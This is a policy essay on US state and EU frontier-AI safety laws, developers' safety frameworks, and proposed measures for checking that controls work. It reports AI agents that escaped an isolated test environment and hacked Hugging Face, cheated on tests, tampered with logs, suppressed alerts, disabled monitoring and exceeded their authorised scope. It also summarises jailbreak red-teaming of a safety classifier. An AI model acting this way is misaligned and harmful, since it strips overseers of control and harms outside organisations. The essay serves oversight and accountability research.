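The California column follows the statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York column follows the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Most of the Illinois details come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text that passed the first chamber. Latham & Watkins report that the signed act has the same penalties and audit duty. The EU duties come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025),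 the dates from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the fine from Article 101 of the AI Act.

A federal law could change much of this. California's act does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three states let officials accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own. Illinois allows this only if the federal rule also requires comparable independent audits.

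In September 2026, the White House chose an agreement instead of a statute. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that dropped its auditor would not break the law by doing only that, but California could seek a penalty if the company had also promised the audit in its state framework.

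### What each duty reaches

All four regimes require more than a document. Each of the state laws requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a developer that leaves a promised control switched off violates the law even if the document is excellent. Individual duties differ in how far they go through the four questions, which range from whether a control exists in writing to whether it reduces harm.

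| Duty | Where it applies | Furthest question it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Have a framework | All four | Is the control written? |
| Follow the framework | All four | Does it operate? |
| Make no false statement about following it | Three states | Does it operate, so far as the developer has said so? |
| Summarise risk assessments of each new model | All four | Does it work, on the developer's account? |
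| Undergo an annual compliance audit | Illinois | Does it operate, on an outsider's account? |
| Test the model by simulated attack | EU | Does it work? |
| Report serious incidents | All four | Did harm occur? |

The duty to follow a framework is only as demanding as the promises in it. Suppose one developer makes 40 specific promises and keeps 38, while a second promises "appropriate safeguards" and puts ten in place. In California, the first has committed two violations and could owe $2 million. The second has probably committed none, although it has done much less. A lawyer would recommend that both make fewer and vaguer promises. A developer can also change a promise it no longer wants to keep, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

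Small differences in wording therefore matter. California and Illinois require a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten topics, including security for unreleased models. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, which gives the state a better argument against an evasive document. One of the ten topics is the use of third parties to assess risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists this as a requirement to use outside evaluators, but the bill requires only that developers describe their approach. That approach could presumably give outsiders a small part.

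The EU's AI Act sets minimum requirements that apply regardless of what a provider has written in its own framework. Providers must test their models by simulated attack, mitigate systemic risks and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A provider could follow its own framework exactly and still break the law if the framework was too weak. "Adequate" is vague, so much will depend on how the Commission interprets it. The code adds that a framework must be at least "state-of-the-art", and that a signatory must assess its own adherence at least once a year and record any lapses and the reasons for them.

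### False statements and the people who might reveal them

The three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework, except statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable at the time. An AI developer in the position of MORSECORP, the defence contractor whose security score was contradicted by an outside assessment, might escape a penalty for its original claim if it could show that the mistake was reasonable. It would have more trouble defending the claim after the assessment, though the laws do not say whether leaving an old statement on a website counts as making it again.

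A false statement can be penalized only after someone discovers that it is false. Under the state AI laws, unlike the False Claims Act, only the attorney general can sue to collect these penalties, and informants get no share. California protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, but its specific protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give those staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response to their report. An engineer who happens to notice that a monitoring system is off might fall outside that group and have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

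The penalties are modest. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, whereas the EU's fine of 3% of revenue would cost it $600 million. New York had planned penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the 2026 amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Coglianese and Lazer's calculation suggests that the lower penalties might deter little. If a promised control costs $5 million to run and the state discovers one lapse in ten, a developer that skips the control saves $5 million and can expect to pay $100,000 for a single violation. California's act doesn't say how to count violations, so this result could change if a court treated each day or each model as a separate violation. A developer might also lose more from public embarrassment than from the fine, particularly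 if its customers are banks or governments.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the review to take place on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

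The Gujarat experiment is a reason to be cautious about this design. Many auditors under the old system there filed false reports even though they also had to meet qualification rules. Illinois has adopted none of the four changes that made those auditors more truthful, which included random assignment and re-checks. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the engrossed bill does not require it to change auditors after a few years.

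The small number of developers could make the problem worse. An audit firm with 15 factories as clients can afford to lose one, but a firm that specialises in frontier models might have only two clients and lose half its income by offending one. On the other hand, an AI audit will attract much more attention than a factory audit. The developer must publish a redacted copy that names the methods used. A firm that approved a developer shortly before a public failure might not get another client.

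The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and reporting duties. Those duties include following the framework, so the auditor should check whether the promised controls are running. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to carry them out. Power's worry about audits applies here, because an auditor can confirm from documents that an executive has authority over safety without learning whether the safeguards work.

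The bill does not tell the auditor to test a model or attack a safeguard, although Cooley suggests that AI audits require companies to demonstrate the "actual effectiveness" of their safeguards. If a developer's framework promised that its filters would pass a particular test, the auditor would have to check that promise, but developers have little incentive to make such commitments.

State officials may see less than the auditor does. The engrossed bill requires the developer to send them a redacted copy, and lets it keep the redactions when they ask for access to the report. Under the EU's code, the AI Office receives frameworks and model reports without redactions, except those that national security law requires. For each relevant test of a model, the provider must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the Office asks. Staff can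 use these samples to judge a test themselves instead of relying on the provider's summary.

The AI Office can do these checks only if it has enough staff. The code's drafters urged the Commission to expand the Office's safety unit to 100 people and warned that staff were already so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. Without enough staff, checks can be left half-finished, as Homeland Security's assessments of important federal systems were in 2019.

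### Incidents that nobody has to report

The incident reports these laws require are the main source of information on harm, but the state definitions leave large gaps. In the three states, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground. A signatory to the EU's code would have to report it within five days of learning that its model was involved.

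The states do require developers to report one kind of failure before anyone is harmed. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such a report is a useful early signal, but the developer has to notice the deception and judge how much the risk has risen.

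Outside researchers will learn little from these incident reports. California exempts them from public records requests and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. New York's totals follow in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Pang and Tanriverdi could compare each federal agency's incidents with its own scores. Statewide totals won't allow the same comparison for AI developers, because they won't show how many incidents each developer had.

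### Scoring the documents

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored companies' published frameworks against dozens of criteria from safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the whole process. The median score was 18%. The frameworks commonly lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk, clear conditions for pausing development, and a systematic search for unknown risks.

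The study also calculated a ceiling of 52%, which is what a company would score if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. A company with the median score could nearly triple it using only ideas that its competitors have published. It would still miss the other 48% of the marks, which no existing framework earns.

A low score can have several causes besides weak controls. A company may protect its model weights well but describe the protection in only one sentence to avoid helping thieves. Methods from aviation and nuclear power may also suit AI poorly. An aircraft designer can estimate the chance of an engine failure from millions of flights. An AI developer would earn marks for publishing a 0.1% annual limit on the chance of a catastrophe, but it may have no sound way to tell whether it is within that limit.

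High scores can also mislead, because a developer could copy a paragraph from a competitor in an afternoon and might gain several points, while the control it describes could take a year to build. The Justice Department's A-plus for its security procedures was misleading for a similar reason. Determining whether a developer's monitoring catches misuse requires examining the monitoring itself.

The score is more informative about the law's reach. The states enforce whatever a developer has promised, so if a framework does not specify when the developer would pause, an attorney general has no commitment on pausing to enforce. If the typical framework contains less than a fifth of what the study looked for, the duty to comply with it may be similarly narrow. This is a rough inference because the study's criteria differ from the ten topics in the state laws.

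The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. It treats the effectiveness of these frameworks, and of many of the safeguards they describe, as uncertain because there is little evidence from real use. The frameworks may still have prevented harm that nobody recorded.

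### A disclosure law that others have measured

New York City has had a narrower AI disclosure requirement for longer. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias within the year before using it, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates. Fines are up to $1,500 per violation.

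The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool picks 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 18 divided by 30, or 0.6. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can post the 0.6, keep using the tool and still comply. Someone bringing a discrimination claim under another law might then use the audit as evidence, which gives employers with bad results a reason not to post them.

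In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers point out that nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these counts, because the law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law or might have nothing to audit. The share of covered employers that posted an audit would be about 5% if all 391 used such tools and 50% if only 36 did.

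The state comptroller's office audited the city's enforcement and published the audit in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because rejected applicants seldom know that software made the decision.

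The AI safety laws avoid part of this problem. Revenue and computing power are firmer tests than whether a tool "substantially assists" a manager, and New York and Illinois will publish lists of registered large developers. A missing framework will therefore be easier to spot than a missing bias audit. Outsiders still can't measure the computing power that went into a model, and California has told its Department of Technology to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. The complaint problem remains in California and New York. Job applicants rarely notice a hiring algorithm, and the public is even less likely to notice that a developer has skipped a promised test.

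### Disclosure first

Supporters of these laws can fairly say that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed technical standards. A rule that prescribed one safeguard in 2025 might have protected against older models while diverting engineers from work on newer ones. California's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail. On this view, regulators should first make developers describe their practices in comparable terms, then see what works and write standards later. This is Coglianese and Lazer's case for requiring companies to plan before regulators set standards.

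Critics reply that a developer writes the standard by which the state will judge it. Edelman's account of how employers shaped the meaning of civil rights law suggests that developers could keep this influence. An attorney general deciding what a reasonable framework contains will naturally look at existing frameworks. Even the EU's "state-of-the-art" requirement depends partly on what the leading providers choose to do, although it should oblige the others to catch up.

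Both sides could be right, since the answer depends on whether anyone turns the disclosures into standards. California's act provides for this only weakly. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the act covers. New York and Illinois ask their agencies to recommend changes to the law itself, and New York's agency can also require developers to report more. None of these laws creates the cycle that Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen proposed, in which performance reports are used to set new minimum standards. The EU's code comes closest to supplying the performance data. Its drafters suggested reviewing the code about every two years, but they had to ask the Commission to set up a way to do so.

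## What AI developers did when their frameworks were tested

Until regulators collect performance data, the best evidence on AI safety frameworks comes from a few occasions in 2026 when a developer had to follow its framework, reinterpret it or rewrite it. Most of these cases involve OpenAI. Outsiders know more about its conduct than about its rivals' because it published long accounts of its own failures and California is suing it. The cases therefore can't show whether OpenAI keeps its promises better or worse than other developers.

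### A coding model and a disputed condition

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. That document commits OpenAI to putting safeguards in place before it releases a High model (Fortune, 2026). Some of these safeguards are meant to stop customers from using the model for attacks. Others address misalignment, the risk that the model deceives the company, hides its abilities or sabotages research when staff use it internally.

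The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without the misalignment safeguards. California's SB 53, which obliges a developer to follow its own framework, had been in force for five weeks. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) described the case as a possible first test of the law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

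The dispute is about whether OpenAI's framework requires misalignment safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, or only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work unsupervised for long periods. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had intended the second reading and believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

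OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity, but it applied the rating because it could not rule that out. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement, yet there it treated the lack of evidence as a reason to omit the extra safeguards. OpenAI considered misuse the more immediate danger, which may justify working on it first. But if it had applied the same precautionary rule to autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading of the framework.

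OpenAI had a partial control in operation. It had monitored for five months how its internal models behaved when staff used them through Codex, and it took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. But it reviewed the activity only afterwards, and it conceded that the monitoring did not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal safeguards report on internal risks. Whether OpenAI broke its promise therefore depends mostly on which reading of the promise is right.

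The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The episode fits Edelman's account of organisations helping to decide what a law requires of them, because OpenAI wrote the rule and then published the interpretation under which it had complied. More simply, OpenAI could have changed the framework, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires so little.

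### Safeguards that testers beat before the release

The evidence on the misuse safeguards is better, because OpenAI had experts attack one of them and published the results. This safeguard is a second AI model that reads both requests and answers and blocks dangerous cyber content. Some testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which get past a safeguard on many different dangerous requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own test.

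| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for universal jailbreaks | 1,375 hours | 6 complete and 14 partial jailbreaks in 21 submissions |
| Search for content that the safeguard should block | 2,151 hours | 132 misses in 279 reports |
| UK AI Security Institute's attack | About 10 hours | One universal jailbreak, which worked on 78% of harmful requests when testers had 200 tries at each |

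OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks did not justify holding back the release and promised to fix them. It cited the nature of the jailbreaks and its other layers of protection, including identity checks and account bans. That judgement may have been sound, since the testers had attacked earlier models and an attacker who makes 200 tries could be detected. But OpenAI did not justify the decision with a pass mark for the safeguard, so outsiders who see how the safeguard performed can't tell how much worse it would have had to perform to stop the release.

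Even so, this is more than federal agencies can show for most of their systems, which have a signed authorisation to operate but no red-team exercise on record.

### The escape in July

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, taking long series of actions without a person directing each step. They got out of OpenAI's isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days.

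OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests. One reason to do so is that a model that refuses to attack anything will appear less capable than it is. But this left isolation and monitoring as the main protections, and both failed. Several state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its isolated environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). If they are right, the isolation was an operating control that nobody had tested well enough.

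The monitoring failure is more awkward for OpenAI. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The EPA ran a badly configured email filter, whereas OpenAI had a control that it believes would have worked but did not run it on the models with the fewest other safeguards. The report's conclusion benefits from hindsight, since a known attack is easier to recognise, and someone would still have had to respond to the alarm.

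Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop reported that the behaviour had emerged in May. OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security, so better isolation alone would not have solved the whole problem.

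Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The state says OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reports, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, that OpenAI investigated first, then asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. In both accounts, OpenAI discovered its own role through contact with Hugging Face, and its monitoring had not stopped the attack.

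### An investigation with limits set by the company

OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. A summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents in separate environments that shared an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, the agents had a general method for cheating on the test, and they later tried to tamper with logs. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

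That is much more access than outsiders normally get. But OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The behaviour had begun in May, so the review left out most of the weeks in which the company could have noticed it. An inspector general decides what to examine at an agency, but an investigator whose scope the developer sets may never examine why managers ignored a warning.

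METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that the investigations would establish which safeguards were active, whether training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address its causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

### Who decides that a model is "Critical"?

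OpenAI's framework has a level above High, called Critical. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems on its own, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI pledged to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. After the breach, several safety specialists said the models appeared to have reached that level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…*).

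OpenAI did not say whether it agreed. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report. Johnston, one of the critics, conceded that the wording left room for dispute, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough. The pledge to halt specified what should happen at the Critical level, but only OpenAI could decide that a model had reached it, and it had not publicly done so by 25 July.

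The breach also weakened OpenAI's defence from February, when the company argued that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the misalignment safeguards because the model lacked long-range autonomy. The July models reportedly operated on their own for days. This is little evidence of what the February model could do, but it shows how quickly that argument could stop applying to OpenAI's models.

### Pauses with and without a pledge

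OpenAI's later conduct is the strongest sign that frameworks can constrain developers. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, Reuters reported. It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model and gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities, Axios reported. After further incidents, it paused more training in late September, according to the Associated Press. It also shelved a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

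OpenAI lost time and probably money because of these decisions. The restrictions on Astra also match what a reader of the framework would expect at the Critical level. But OpenAI did all of this after a public disaster, while attorneys general in several states were questioning it, so a developer with no framework might have done much the same.

In a rough parallel, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its own framework in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if it was without adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One reason for such a condition is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, it loses ground and the danger may be no smaller. But the condition also makes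 a pledge to pause weakest when competition is closest, which is when a developer is most tempted to cut corners.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* notes that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had got into three outside organisations during tests. Anthropic blamed misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so here too the actual test setup differed from the written one. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

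A company that had pledged to halt and Anthropic, which had withdrawn its pledge, both paused part of their work in the same summer after their models broke into other organisations. This suggests that a serious incident can cause a pause without any written promise, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two companies, which paused in different ways. Anthropic's old pledge also covered development as a whole, and a partial pause is a much smaller sacrifice.

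The table sets each decision beside the framework and the other pressures on the company.

| Decision in 2026 | What the company's framework required | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rates GPT-5.3-Codex High and adds access checks (February) | Safeguards before release | SB 53 newly in force; no known incident |
| OpenAI leaves out misalignment safeguards (February) | In dispute | A rival lead in AI coding |
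| OpenAI pauses training (August) | A halt at the Critical level, which OpenAI had not yet declared | The breach; letters from states |
| Anthropic pauses some training (August) | No general pledge to pause since February | Its own breaches |
| OpenAI restricts Astra (September) | Safeguards for a Critical model | The breach; California's investigation |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Unclear | Further incidents; customers who need reliable agents |

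The first row is the best evidence for the frameworks, although it concerns the least burdensome decision. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a rating it could have disputed, and accepted some restrictions as a result, before any public failure. The restrictions were light, since anyone with an account could use the advanced cyber capabilities by default, and only people who used them often had to prove their identity. SB 53 might also explain the decision, because by February a false statement about following the framework could have cost the company $1 million.

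### Two kinds of delay

California's complaint also concerns an intrusion in Australia. OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The intrusion involved a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September.

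That gap could include both the time OpenAI took to notice the access and the time it took to tell anyone. OpenAI said in the autumn that it had been reviewing its models' activity more broadly and notifying affected organisations, so it may have noticed late and then reported promptly. A reporting deadline shortens only the time between noticing and reporting. Suppose an agent enters a system on 15 June, the developer finds the evidence on 1 September and the law allows 15 days to report it. A report on 16 September would meet the deadline even though it came 93 days after the agent entered the system.

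SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, says the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules for a similar reason. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs could arguably meet the law's separate definition of deceptive behaviour, but only if they also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI itself announced the attack on 21 July, about a week after it ended. The law deserves little credit for that announcement, since Hugging Face already knew about the attack and could have made it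 public.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that this breaks with the usual assumption that companies prefer fewer rules. The proposal is sensible because it would require the control that was missing in July, although a sceptic could argue that OpenAI was already building such monitoring, so the rule would mostly impose costs on its competitors.

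### A lawsuit under older laws

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The case therefore rests mainly on laws much older than SB 53. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on the claims. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

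OpenAI told the public that it tested models under strict control, and those statements are now evidence against it. If the state wins, the company's published assurances will have mattered, though not by the route SB 53 provides. Other developers may respond by promising less.

The civil penalties could be small, depending on how a court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two OpenAI entities would owe a total of $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted every misled customer, the total would be far larger. The state also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company much more.

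OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The severity of most of these incidents is unknown, and they are not all confirmed attacks on outsiders. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even so, the public learned the number from a state investigation and not from the reports that SB 53 requires.

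OpenAI's repairs have also had problems. Its August plan included better monitoring and alerts for its research systems. In early October, according to the state, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for finding and disclosing the fault, and new systems often have faults at first. But a September check of whether the plan existed, or even whether the monitoring was on, could have missed the problem.

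SB 53 has not yet produced public data that would show how common such cases are. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but say California still has to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. The state's first anonymised incident totals are due in January 2027. If the law's definitions exclude the Hugging Face attack, the total for 2026 could be zero.

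## Measurements that would tell a working AI control from a written one

Even if incidents were perfectly defined, a count of zero would be weak evidence that developers' controls work. Suppose each of ten developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, and better controls would halve it. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 55% with the weak controls and 74% with the better ones, so no catastrophe is the more likely outcome in both cases. Showing with 95% confidence that a developer's annual risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe, summed across developers.

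Near misses are more common, but a developer has to notice them before anyone can count them. Better evidence comes from facts an assessor can check at any time or test events an assessor can create. The table lists six measures.

| Measure | Definition | Data needed | Who should collect it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage weighted by use | Share of all model activity that a control reaches | Total activity, from computing records; the control's own logs | An assessor with access to internal systems | Leave activity out of the total; count a weak monitor as full coverage |
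| Re-test pass rate | Share of randomly chosen controls that work when outsiders test them | A complete list of controls reported as working | An assessor who draws the sample | Pad the list with easy controls; tidy up before an announced visit |
| Detection of planted cases | Share of harmless staged violations that the developer catches in time | A secret list of cases; alarm and review logs | An assessor, with the knowledge of very few insiders | Tune the monitor to familiar cases; flag everything |
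| Time to verified repair | Days from finding a fault to passing a re-test, counting faults still open | A dated log that nobody can alter | Whoever found the fault | Log faults late; play down their severity |
| Self-report gap | Difference between the developer's claim and the re-test result | Claims filed before the assessor picks the sample | A regulator or assessor | Make claims too vague to contradict |
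| Changed decisions | Decisions on training, release or access that the framework altered, with dates | The plan before the review, the outcome and the reason | The board, with copies to a regulator | Announce plans in order to cancel them; relabel commercial delays |

### What share of the activity a control reaches

A developer that monitors nine of its ten products can truthfully report 90% coverage. But if the tenth product accounts for 90% of all use, the monitoring covers only 10% of use. To weight coverage by use, an assessor multiplies each product's share of use by the fraction of that use the developer monitors, then adds up the results. Federal encryption figures were misleading for the same reason, because they counted systems rather than devices.

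Weighting by use can hide a different problem, because the most dangerous activity may be a tiny part of the total. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported less than 0.1% of traffic as unmonitored. Yet OpenAI's monitors that read models' written reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. If a company's agents ran 10 million sessions a month, 0.1% would be 10,000 sessions, several times the number of agents in that incident (roughly 1,200).

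Developers should therefore report coverage separately for agents that can do the most harm, such as those with access to model weights, training systems or sensitive data. Monitoring everything with the most capable system is expensive, so developers often use a cheaper monitor widely and keep a better one for activity they consider risky. A single coverage percentage would hide this difference, so they should also report which monitor covers which activity.

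Total agent activity has to be measured outside the monitoring system, which has no record of what it missed. When METR examined Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, it found kinds of agent activity that the system did not cover. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. An assessor who compares the logs with the computing time that agents used might notice such gaps. Automated evidence of the kind that FedRAMP 20x collects would need the same comparison.

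### Re-testing controls at random

Suppose a developer reports 300 controls as working. An assessor tests 30 of them, chosen at random, and finds that six do not work. The best estimate of the failure rate is 20%, but the 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 10% to 37%. The assessor can reject the claim that nearly everything works, but can't tell whether the problem is moderate or severe.

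Even finding no failures in 30 tests would only just rule out a failure rate of 10%, since the chance of that result at a 10% rate is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A slightly lower rate would remain plausible. Ruling out a rate above 1%, which here means four or more broken controls, would take about 160 tests with no failures, or more than half of the list.

Small developers are easier to assess. If a company has only 60 controls, an assessor who tests 30 has checked half of them. If five of the 60 were broken, there would be less than a 3% chance that all 30 tested controls would pass.

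A random sample gives every control the same chance of being tested, regardless of its importance. If ten of the 300 controls protect model weights, a sample of 30 will include only one of them on average. It makes sense to test all of the most important controls and sample the rest.

A framework's commitments must be turned into a list of controls before anyone can test them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest a method from financial auditing. The company writes an objective for each commitment, such as keeping its safety analysis accurate after a model's release, and lists the controls that support it. The reviewer then tests a random sample of those controls. In their example, one control is a quarterly review of threats, which the reviewer marks "yes" or "no".

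That answer shows whether the review takes place, but not whether it has ever found a threat. Homewood and colleagues accept this limit, since they distinguish compliance, which means following the framework, from adequacy, which means that the framework and its controls are good enough. A useful re-test should therefore attempt what the control is supposed to prevent, wherever that is safe. A 95% pass rate also means something very different for scheduled meetings than for attempted break-ins.

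Homewood and colleagues warn of "review-time behavior", in which staff change their habits around an expected visit. Visits on random dates would make that harder, and a developer could still have a liaison ready to receive the assessors.

### Comparing the claim with the result

A re-test shows which controls work, and comparing its results with the developer's own report shows how far to trust that report. Suppose two developers each have 100 controls, of which 76 work. One reports 95 as working, and re-tests show that 20% of those 95 fail. The other reports exactly the 76 that work. Their models have the same protection, but a regulator can rely on the second developer's next report and should reduce the first developer's count of working controls by about a fifth.

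A developer scores better on this comparison if it admits that a control is broken, whereas admitting it doesn't improve a simple pass rate. The comparison works only if the developer files its claims before the assessor draws the sample. Otherwise, the developer can correct them once it knows what the assessor will test. A control may also break between the report and the test, so a mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, and this is one reason to test soon after the report. The re-checks in the Gujarat pollution experiment had the same weakness.

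Assessors can compare numbers in the same way. Anthropic has reported that its monitors catch more than 80% of the misconduct in its tests, according to Charnock and colleagues, who suggest that outside evaluators verify such figures. If an outside evaluator got 60% on comparable cases, the difference would need explaining even if neither party had made a mistake.

### Planted cases, and models that recognise a test

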